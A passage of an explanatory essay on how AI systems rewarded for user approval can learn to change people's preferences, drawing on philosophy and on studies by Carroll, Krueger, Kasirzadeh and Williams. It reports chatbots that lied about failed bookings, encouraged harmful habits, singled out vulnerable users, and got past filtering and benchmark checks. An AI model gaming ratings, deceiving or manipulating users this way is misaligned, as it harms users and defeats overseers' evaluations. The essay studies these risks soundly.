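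She argues that nobody can make such a decision rationally, in the sense of picking the best option. Nadia can reason only from her current beliefs and desires, and she doesn't know which ones will replace them. She may still be able to decide reasonably by breaking the decision into smaller steps that she can undo. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with a job offer abroad can first teach there for a term. A helper who follows this advice will look for a trial period in each career before trying to work out which is better.

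Ullmann-Margalit also warns that small steps can lead a person to drift, which means making a series of minor decisions without seeing that together they will determine the course of her life. Some people get into marriages, careers and even crime this way. So someone who arranges small steps for Nadia should also tell her where they lead and check periodically that she still wants to go there.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit made the broader claim that a person's most basic norms are like the axioms of a proof, which nobody can justify from within the proof. Ben-Menahem quotes this claim in *Changing one's mind* (2020) and replies that people's beliefs don't form such a tidy system. People revise their norms when following them leads to results they hadn't foreseen and don't like, much as scientists revise a theory when its predictions fail. If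 this is right, a trial period can give Nadia reasons to change even her basic values.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who change their values on purpose. The encyclopedia's example is someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. At first she can't taste what connoisseurs taste, so she can't yet value it as they do. Callard says the learner has a proleptic reason, a provisional one that points to a good she only dimly grasps. It is rational for her to take a wine class even though she can't yet fully explain why. Callard thinks becoming a parent is often less abrupt than Paul suggests, because people may spend years thinking about it and learning what it involves.

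If Nadia aspires to the outlook that career B would give her, a helper can treat her current score of 4 as a beginner's score and encourage her through the dull early months, as a good teacher would. But Callard's account doesn't cover changes that a person merely expects. Aneri foresees that police work would make her more conformist, but she doesn't aspire to that. Aspiration also leaves people open to exploitation, because someone who only vaguely understands a goal depends on others to explain it. A cult leader, for example, can tell a doubtful recruit that her doubts show how much she still has to learn.

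### Wanting less, and binding oneself

Some people change what they want because they can't get it. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it formed in this way without the person's intending it. Suppose nobody will hire Nadia for career A, and her rating of it falls from 10 to 3. She now prefers career B, which she rates 4, although B has not improved and she has learned nothing about A. A helper who looked only at her present preferences would report that she had got what she wanted.

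Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to make the option available again. If Nadia goes back to wanting A as soon as someone offers her a job in it, her preference probably depended on what she could get. So a helper should try to widen a person's choices before relying on her stated preferences.

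A preference can deserve weight even if hardship shaped it. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has not deceived himself, and outsiders may be worse judges of his life than he is. According to the encyclopedia, studies of how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggest that such comparisons are difficult. A helper can therefore treat adaptation as a reason to ask more questions and offer more options, but not as permission to overrule the person.

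People also try to stop their later selves from acting on new preferences. Ulysses tied to the mast is the easiest case to defend, because he expected his desire to go to the Sirens to pass and his old desire to return. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can opt in to a pension scheme that will donate 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, but he can't reverse the decision. He approves today, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Unlike Ulysses, he has no reason to think he will ever change back.

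Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. Years later he asks. If she refuses, she denies a middle-aged man control of his own property because of what he believed in his youth. If she agrees, she breaks her promise to the young man, who by his own account is as good as dead and can't release her from it.

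Parfit's view that commitments weaken as a person changes suggests that she should give the promise less weight as the years pass. But if every change of mind weakened a promise, people couldn't bind themselves against the changes they most feared. A helper can reduce the problem by asking, when the person gives the instruction, whether they expect the change to be temporary and what would be a good reason to release the helper from the instruction. Alice's assistant could have asked her this before agreeing to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food.

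### Would a wiser self settle it?

Russell's proposal to consult people's meta-preferences can sometimes resolve the disagreement. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires. But meta-preferences can change too. *Big Decisions* mentions a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become a boring parent like his friends. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy to be that kind of person. Appealing to his preferences about his meta-preferences raises the same question. Pettigrew also doubts that meta-preferences always deserve priority, since someone whose preference and meta-preference conflict could sensibly revise either one.

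Another approach is to ask what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and was not confused. Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory of 1952 defined right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary observer who knows all the facts and is impartial and consistent. Peter Railton (1986) applied a similar idea to a single person's good. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids, so a friend would help him more by offering water than by bringing the milk.

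It is easy to imagine a fully informed Lonnie, because he wants to feel better and is missing only one fact. To be fully informed, Nadia would need to know what it is like to live as each of her possible selves. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge without distorting some of it. If Nadia fully absorbed the outlook of career A, she might no longer be able to appreciate that of career B, and the order in which she learned about them could affect which she preferred. There would then be several fully informed Nadias, and we would again have to choose which one should count.

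In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed idealising the wishes of humanity as a whole and making them the goal of a future AI far more capable than people. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. One advantage of the proposal is that it leaves room for moral progress, so it wouldn't lock in the prejudices of the AI's builders.

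The proposal leaves important details open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that somebody must decide whose wishes to extrapolate, such as whether to include people with severe dementia. The designers would also have to decide how much learning and growth to simulate, and different choices could give different results. The man with the boxes can open box B and see that the AI was right, but if the AI told Nadia that a wiser version of herself would choose B, she couldn't check. She could accept the advice only by trusting the process that produced it.

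## Why would a system rewarded for satisfying people learn to change them?

A system that learns from Nadia's reactions can act without settling which of her selves ought to count. If people who have changed in a certain way give more reward than people who haven't, training can produce a system that changes people in that way.

### How training finds the change

Developers might train a news app by counting each click as reward. The app shows a reader some articles, she clicks on a few, and training makes the choices that came before the clicks a little more likely. Whether she clicks depends on the articles, the time of day and her tastes, all of which are part of the app's environment. If her tastes depend on what she has been reading, the app's earlier choices affect its later reward by changing her tastes.

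Suppose that, by chance, the app shows some readers a run of crime stories. They click less than usual at first, but a few weeks later many of them have become anxious about crime and click on almost every crime story. If the reward includes those later clicks, training credits them to the earlier run, and the next version of the app produces such runs more often. This requires only that some choices change people, that the changed people click more, and that the app tries those choices often enough for training to pick up the difference. It can happen without anyone intending to make readers anxious and without the app representing anxiety. If the anxiety took years to develop and the data covered only a month, the app would probably never learn to cause it.

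*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites evidence that users tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random. So an app that has learned nothing yet may already influence its readers in various ways, and training can use the resulting data to find which influences raise reward. But some people resist, and the paper models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from changing much. Their resistance makes influence less rewarding for the system.

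A system that adapts to each person can learn what influences that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objectives end up looking like the user's own wishes.

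### A model in which the person can change

The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues makes this mechanism precise. It has five parts:

- S, the set of situations the world can be in.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single one is written θ.
- A, the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that situation s and cognitive state θ turn into s′ and θ′ when the system takes action a.
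- R(s, a, s′; θ), the number that a person in cognitive state θ gives to taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′.

Without Θ, this would be the standard model of reinforcement learning. Adding Θ lets the system's actions change how the person evaluates things. It also lets any version of the person evaluate any step, so Alice today can rate a burger that a less health-conscious Alice would eat next year.

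A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects her ratings, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her in that state. They would prefer not to say that someone's reward function has changed when she stops wanting breakfast because she has just eaten it, but they doubt that any method can separate all such influences from preferences. Beliefs cause a similar problem because reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. When Alice learns that the salad has more calories than the burger, for example, her measured reward function changes but her goal doesn't. So in this model, a system can influence people's reward functions by teaching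 them as well as by manipulating them.

The model doesn't say which cognitive state should judge each step. The real-time reward objective has the person judge each step as she is at that step. The system maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … , with H terms in all,

where θ₀ is her cognitive state at the start, θ₁ her state one step later, and so on. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this. The objective sounds reasonable, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. But the system's actions help determine θ₁, θ₂ and all the later judges.

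A system can influence people this way without using words. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where each soup needs three onions and one plate. The player wants a high score, but she also enjoys certain jobs. She can get at most one point of enjoyment per soup if she cares only about plates, but three if she cares only about onions. Doing a job makes her like it more, and each onion she delivers moves her taste half of the remaining way towards caring only about onions. A robot maximising real-time reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. She still wants a high score, so she does the job she can, and she comes to enjoy it.

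### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's central example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and then he rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the system does nothing, he returns to his original state.

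Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories receives a reward of −100 once and 100 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. A system that does nothing receives a total of 10H.

| Steps counted | Always show them | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the system does better by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist than by leaving him alone. The exact value of leaving him alone hardly matters, because influencing him would still become the better choice at the third step if that value were 0 rather than 10.

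The 800 combines the judgments of two versions of Bob who disagree. The original Bob judges one of those ten steps, and the conspiracy theorist judges the other nine. If the original Bob judged all ten, showing him conspiracy theories would score −1,000 and doing nothing would score 100. If the conspiracy theorist judged all ten, showing him conspiracy theories would score 1,000 and doing nothing would score −1,000.

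Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on whether the original Bob or the conspiracy-theorist Bob judges every step. Maximizing real-time reward still selects a policy, but it lets the system's actions determine how many steps each Bob judges.

To say that the system influenced Bob, we also need to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best meets it influences the person. In Bob's case, real-time reward creates one as soon as the system counts reward over three steps.

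This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "incentive". Suppose developers reward a system only for acting unpredictably, and its random behaviour changes the people around it. The system has an influence incentive even though it gets no reward for changing them. An earlier definition by Tom Everitt and colleagues depends instead on whether the system could get a different reward if it could set the person's preferences directly. The broader definition suits a problem in which harm can occur without anyone intending it, but an influence incentive doesn't by itself show that the system benefits from the change.

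The baseline is hard to define in practice. A chatbot can stay silent, but a recommender has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran add that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A 14-year-old's tastes will change a lot in a year whatever an app does, so comparing them with her tastes a year earlier would greatly overstate the app's influence.

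### Could converting Bob be the right answer?

A defender of real-time reward could accept the arithmetic and conclude that the system should convert Bob, because he dislikes one step and enjoys all the others, much as someone might dislike the first week of a new job. This reasoning assumes that we can add ratings from different times, and that a rating of 100 from Bob the conspiracy theorist is worth as much as a rating of 100 from the original Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and the second raises the same problem of scale as comparing the scores of Nadia's different selves.

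Bob's −100 may be too small a penalty for a change that could last for years. To prevent his conversion over H steps, he would have to rate the first exposure at about −(90H − 100), or −89,900 for a thousand steps. But if Bob may adjust his rating to get the result he wants, the conspiracy theorist may do the same and raise his 100 until conversion scores higher again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two could keep outbidding each other forever.

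Real-time reward can also favour influence that no version of the person wants. In another of their examples, a person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points, so they agree on what the system should do. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets more reward by influencing her because this makes her rate everything more highly.

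The influenced person may be happier, but justifying the influence on that ground requires a theory of welfare that puts happiness above her own ranking, both when she has been influenced and when she has not. Training a system on real-time reward would apply that theory without anyone having argued for it.

### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired and won't want to be nudged.

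By real-time reward, the best policy over three or more steps is to nudge Diana, just as it was to convert Bob. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will think the trainer is doing its job with Diana. Others will find it paternalistic, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace. Suppose the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any rule that takes only the five parts of the model as its input would treat at least one of them wrongly, because the input is the same in both cases and the rule would give the same answer.

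An obvious objection is that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy, and the description of the two cases omits these facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact and turn it into ratings. They also note that a person in their model can object to being influenced only by giving the influencing action a low rating, and cannot directly rate the change from one cognitive state to another. They suggest that a later version could allow such ratings.

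The example therefore leaves open whether some formal rule could tell Bob from Diana, but it shows that developers can't work out which changes to bring about just from accurate ratings and knowledge of how those ratings change. They also need to know how a change comes about and what it does to the person, and they have to judge whether that is acceptable.

### Why longer horizons make influence pay

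Changing someone often reduces a system's reward at first, because the system may have to annoy the person or spend time on persuasion that it could have spent on pleasing them. A system with a short horizon may not count enough later reward to make up for this loss. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, any lasting gain in reward makes influence worthwhile once the horizon is long enough.

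In these cases the person has just two cognitive states, her original state θ and a changed state θ⁺. The number of situations and actions is finite, and each action has a certain result. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a situation that it can reach, and she can never change back. To compare the long-run results, they define the average reward per step,

r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h → ∞, of (1/h) × the real-time reward over the first h steps,

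for a system that follows policy π starting from situation s, with the person in state θ. Suppose that for some positive number ε there is a policy π such that

r̄(π, s⁺, θ⁺) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ) > ε.

Here s⁺ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. By the theorem, real-time reward then creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

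The proof depends on the loss from the change being limited while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses C reward in total and then adds g per step, the gain makes up for the loss after C/g steps. Suppose Alice's assistant loses 60 points of satisfaction in awkward conversations while it talks her out of her worries, then gains half a point a day once they are gone. The gain makes up for the loss after 120 days. If the developers count a month of reward, the assistant gets more by leaving her worries alone, but if they count a year, it gets more by removing them. Making the gain ten times smaller would only delay the break-even point to 1,200 days.

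Carroll and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as weak. That is fair for the size of the gain, which can be tiny, but less so for the other conditions, because real people relapse and don't all react the same way to the same remark. Even Bob's case falls outside the theorem, since he recovers whenever the system does nothing. Influencing him still earns more reward because the system can renew the influence at every step and collect 100 each time. If a change wore off and renewing it gave up a lot of reward, a longer horizon might not favour influence at all. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A maths tutor whose pupil hates the first month and then comes to love the subject can meet the same conditions.

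### Why shorter horizons don't solve the problem

Keeping horizons as short as possible, as the theorem might suggest, would make some influence impossible to learn. If changing someone takes 50 steps, a system that trains over 10 never completes the change. But short horizons would also rule out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching a difficult idea over several lessons, and they wouldn't rule out harmful influence that works in a single step.

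Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline gets more clicks now but leaves readers disillusioned and less willing to click later. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 8 for clickbait and 5 for real news, while a disillusioned reader gives 1 for anything. A system that counts only one step shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. If it counts two steps, opening with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9, while opening with news can earn at least 5 + 5 = 10. The short horizon causes the harm here, because the system doesn't count the effect of lost trust on later rewards. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar pattern in which a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content. According to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

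The result also depends on what "two steps" means. If the session ends after two steps, the best plan is to show news and then clickbait, for a total of 13, because nothing after the second step counts. If the system instead looks two steps ahead before each choice, it keeps showing news, because each choice still affects a later step that counts. So two developers could both report a horizon of two and get different behaviour.

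Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait can introduce a worse problem, addictive recommendations. A system can discover clickbait from single clicks, but it would need a longer horizon to discover that some patterns of recommendations are addictive. Even for one kind of influence, a longer horizon may encourage it at some lengths and discourage it at others. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step.

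| Horizon | Influence | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 16 would wrongly conclude that the system never had a reason to influence anyone. The paper predicts that in most real cases the answer will settle as the horizon grows, though it also constructs an artificial case in which the answer keeps flipping with every extra step.

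The outcome also depends on how far ahead the user looks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who can steer an algorithm by choosing what to engage with. If she looks only a short way ahead, she engages fully with tempting content, which suits the algorithm's objective and can leave her with much to regret. If she looks far enough ahead, she spends a fixed number of steps steering the algorithm towards what she prefers, and her losses then stop growing. This offers some hope for patient users, but people find it hard to be patient, which is largely why tempting content is a problem.

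Developers may also be optimising over a long horizon without knowing it. Carroll and colleagues report that in 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how much watch time it would lead to over the whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but retraining can lengthen its horizon. Developers keep retraining the predictor on what users did under the previous version, so its predictions come to include the effects of the system's own later choices. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would find. Real systems may fall well short of this, because accurate predictions are hard to get and platforms also filter and reorder what the predictor suggests. Still, the longest period covered by any measure developers optimise is a better guide to their horizon than the number of choices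 the system makes at a time. If they score recommendations by whether users are still subscribed in three months, a change in users that takes two months to affect subscriptions can raise the score.

A longer horizon helps only with harms that eventually reduce the reward. It helps with clickbait, because disillusioned readers click less. But once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he rates every further one at 100, so counting more steps only increases the total reward for converting him.

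## Have trained systems learned to do this?

An incentive to change people doesn't mean that training will produce a system that acts on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three stages. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's score. It is revealed if the training method would find that behaviour given enough data and a large enough model. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The calculations about Bob and the conspiracy theories show only that an incentive is present.

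A system can also raise its ratings without changing what anyone wants. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to book a table and then rates it. If the booking fails and the assistant tells her it succeeded, it has gamed the rating, because she would withdraw her approval if she knew the facts. If it praises her choice of restaurant because she enjoys praise, it has flattered a preference she already had. If months of its suggestions leave her wanting expensive meals she used to consider a waste of money, it has changed a preference. Researchers can demonstrate gaming just by comparing the rating with the facts, but to demonstrate a changed preference they have to measure what Alice wants before and after, and estimate what she would have wanted without the assistant.

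### Early experiments with simulated people

Krueger and colleagues began with a game that has no people in it. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point, whatever it did in the previous round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should therefore defect, and programs that learned by a standard method nearly always did.

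The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes a learning program by running many copies at once and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round. But a copy that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2, so selection favoured the cooperators, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Q-learning, another common method, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, and it led to cooperation in three of five runs without any selection. A program that mostly repeats its last move has usually cooperated just before it cooperates again, which makes cooperating look better than it is. So developers can train a system to consider only the current round and still get one that gives up reward now for more later.

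Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that scored points for predicting what type of article each simulated user would click. They programmed the users to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and to come back more often if they liked that topic. The recommender could become more accurate by changing users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and users' interests changed sooner and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

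The researchers built drift into this simulation, so users' interests would have drifted under any recommender. They found that changing the training method, without changing the score, made the drift larger. The audience also narrowed, which suggests caution about Russell's claim that algorithms make people more predictable. A platform's users can become more predictable on average because the unpredictable ones have left, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

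Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested something closer to Russell's scenario. Their recommender showed each of five simulated users 30 political posts, choosing each post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. The most left-wing user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed users to click on more of their own side's posts after seeing posts from the other side, up to 75%, citing research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

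For left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, what he already liked. The recommender recorded only how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked, and had no variable for anyone's opinions.

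Polarising users could increase total clicks despite losing some at first. Showing the most left-wing user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If eight such posts raise his click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the limit of 75%, the recommender recovers the 2.4 lost clicks after seven more left-wing posts. Yet a much simpler method, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Repeated training therefore kept producing recommenders that polarised users, even though they gained little by it.

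If we treat a user's chance of clicking as a preference, this recommender learned to change preferences. But the researchers had decided in advance how its posts would affect people, and they call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The experiment shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect. It doesn't show whether real readers respond this way, or strongly enough for a recommender to detect.

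### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, as a stand-in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

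A third language model wrote about 128,000 different situations as starting points for the conversations. Each conversation lasted one or two turns and took place in one of four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to continue a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, to suggest that the user shouldn't go, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
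| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some of its advice about risky activities and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original model.

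These results mix different kinds of behaviour. In the booking setting, the chatbot gamed the rating, since the user would not have approved if she had known she had no ticket. In the politics setting, it flattered opinions that users already held. In the therapy setting, it mostly flattered users too, but many of them also wanted to stop, much as Alice wanted both to eat well and to order fast food, and the chatbot learned to support whichever wish brought the better rating.

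The advice setting comes closest to changing a preference. The users were undecided, and the chatbot's selective account made them more likely to take the risk. By Strohmaier and Messerli's standard, though, their new preference was derived from a false picture of the risks, and correcting that picture should reverse it. The setting also favored the chatbot's behavior, because Williams and colleagues arranged for users who took the risk to enjoy it, at least at first, and to give better ratings as a result.

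Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests that a system has changed people more lastingly, for example by altering their values. They don't claim to have shown such a change.

### Singling out a few users

Because not all users would welcome encouragement of a harmful habit, Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into a vulnerable group, who rated such encouragement highly, and a group who didn't. The chatbot received notes on each user's history and character, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

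The arithmetic shows what it needs in order to do this. Suppose a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. If p is the chance that the user is vulnerable, the reply raises the expected rating when

pg > (1 − p)l.

If g and l are equal, p must be more than one half. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds that a user is vulnerable start at 1 to 49. The chatbot therefore needs a clue more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, and a note that the user is gullible easily meets that requirement.

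That makes the experiment sound rather artificial, but Williams and colleagues also tested other clues, in variants where half the users were vulnerable. When the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster than before. The clue didn't have to mean anything, as long as it predicted the rating. When the two groups began with identical messages and the chatbot could learn about them only by talking, it made more mistakes and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Clues about real people are probably less reliable than these favourite colours, but a commercial chatbot may have months of conversations in which to find them.

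This kind of targeting is hard to detect because a test can't trigger the behaviour unless it includes the relevant clue. Williams and colleagues used existing tests to check the trained chatbots for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots that had learned to treat every user badly. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores matched those of the original model.

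Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't have settled the matter either. The researchers asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They got more than vague answers only by using an extreme prompt to ask repeatedly for the motive behind each motive. Written reasoning may also not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are poor evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

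### How far the safeguards helped

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought it was working.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, check the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything rated above two removed. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version clearly did best.

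The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtler steering. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Being talked out of booking may be worse for the user than the lie, which she would discover when she arrived at the hotel.

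The experiment tested two inexpensive remedies on a small chatbot, with a small model as the filter. A better filter might catch more. But the result suggests that removing the worst examples leaves the incentive in place, and training then favours whatever the filter allows.

### What simulated users leave unproven

The ratings came from a language model that researchers had told how to behave, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes this less important, because even a small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn the behaviour. This is a good answer if the minority exists and a chatbot can recognise it, but it leaves open how small the minority can get before training no longer teaches one to target it.

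Real people also find out after the conversation ends that they have no hotel room, complain, and stop using the service. A simulated user who exists for two turns can't do any of this, and has no lasting values for the chatbot to change. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they saw with one or two. So they could not test whether a long horizon makes lasting influence worthwhile, as the theorem of Carroll and colleagues predicts.

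Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users, which would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify. They point instead to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about the answers to factual and programming questions. This is another case of gaming the rating, although a model usually knows nothing about its paid evaluators. A chatbot that knows its user has more information it could use to do this.

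### Training on real users' reactions

Companies train on signals from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant, where users can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, which differed only in how much weight Love reactions had in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

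| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. When Han and colleagues pushed the reward too far, it also began adding repetitive affectionate goodbyes. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye can attract one without the answer being any better. Adding goodbyes therefore games the rating, though in a way that looks harmless. The warmer tone is better described as flattering an existing taste, since some users evidently liked it. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on Love reactions. One reason may be that people rarely send hearts when an assistant refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse.

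Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. The objective therefore indirectly reflects a longer period. But a Love reaction doesn't show whether a user wants more warmth from a chatbot than she used to.

Later work at Meta relied less on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all optimised for engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. The researchers tried several signals from users but kept only two, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these to select training examples, and say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning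 is an open question. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and the best raised one measure of its depth by 19.4%. Better conversation, flattery or growing attachment could each explain such a rise, and a week is too short to tell them apart.

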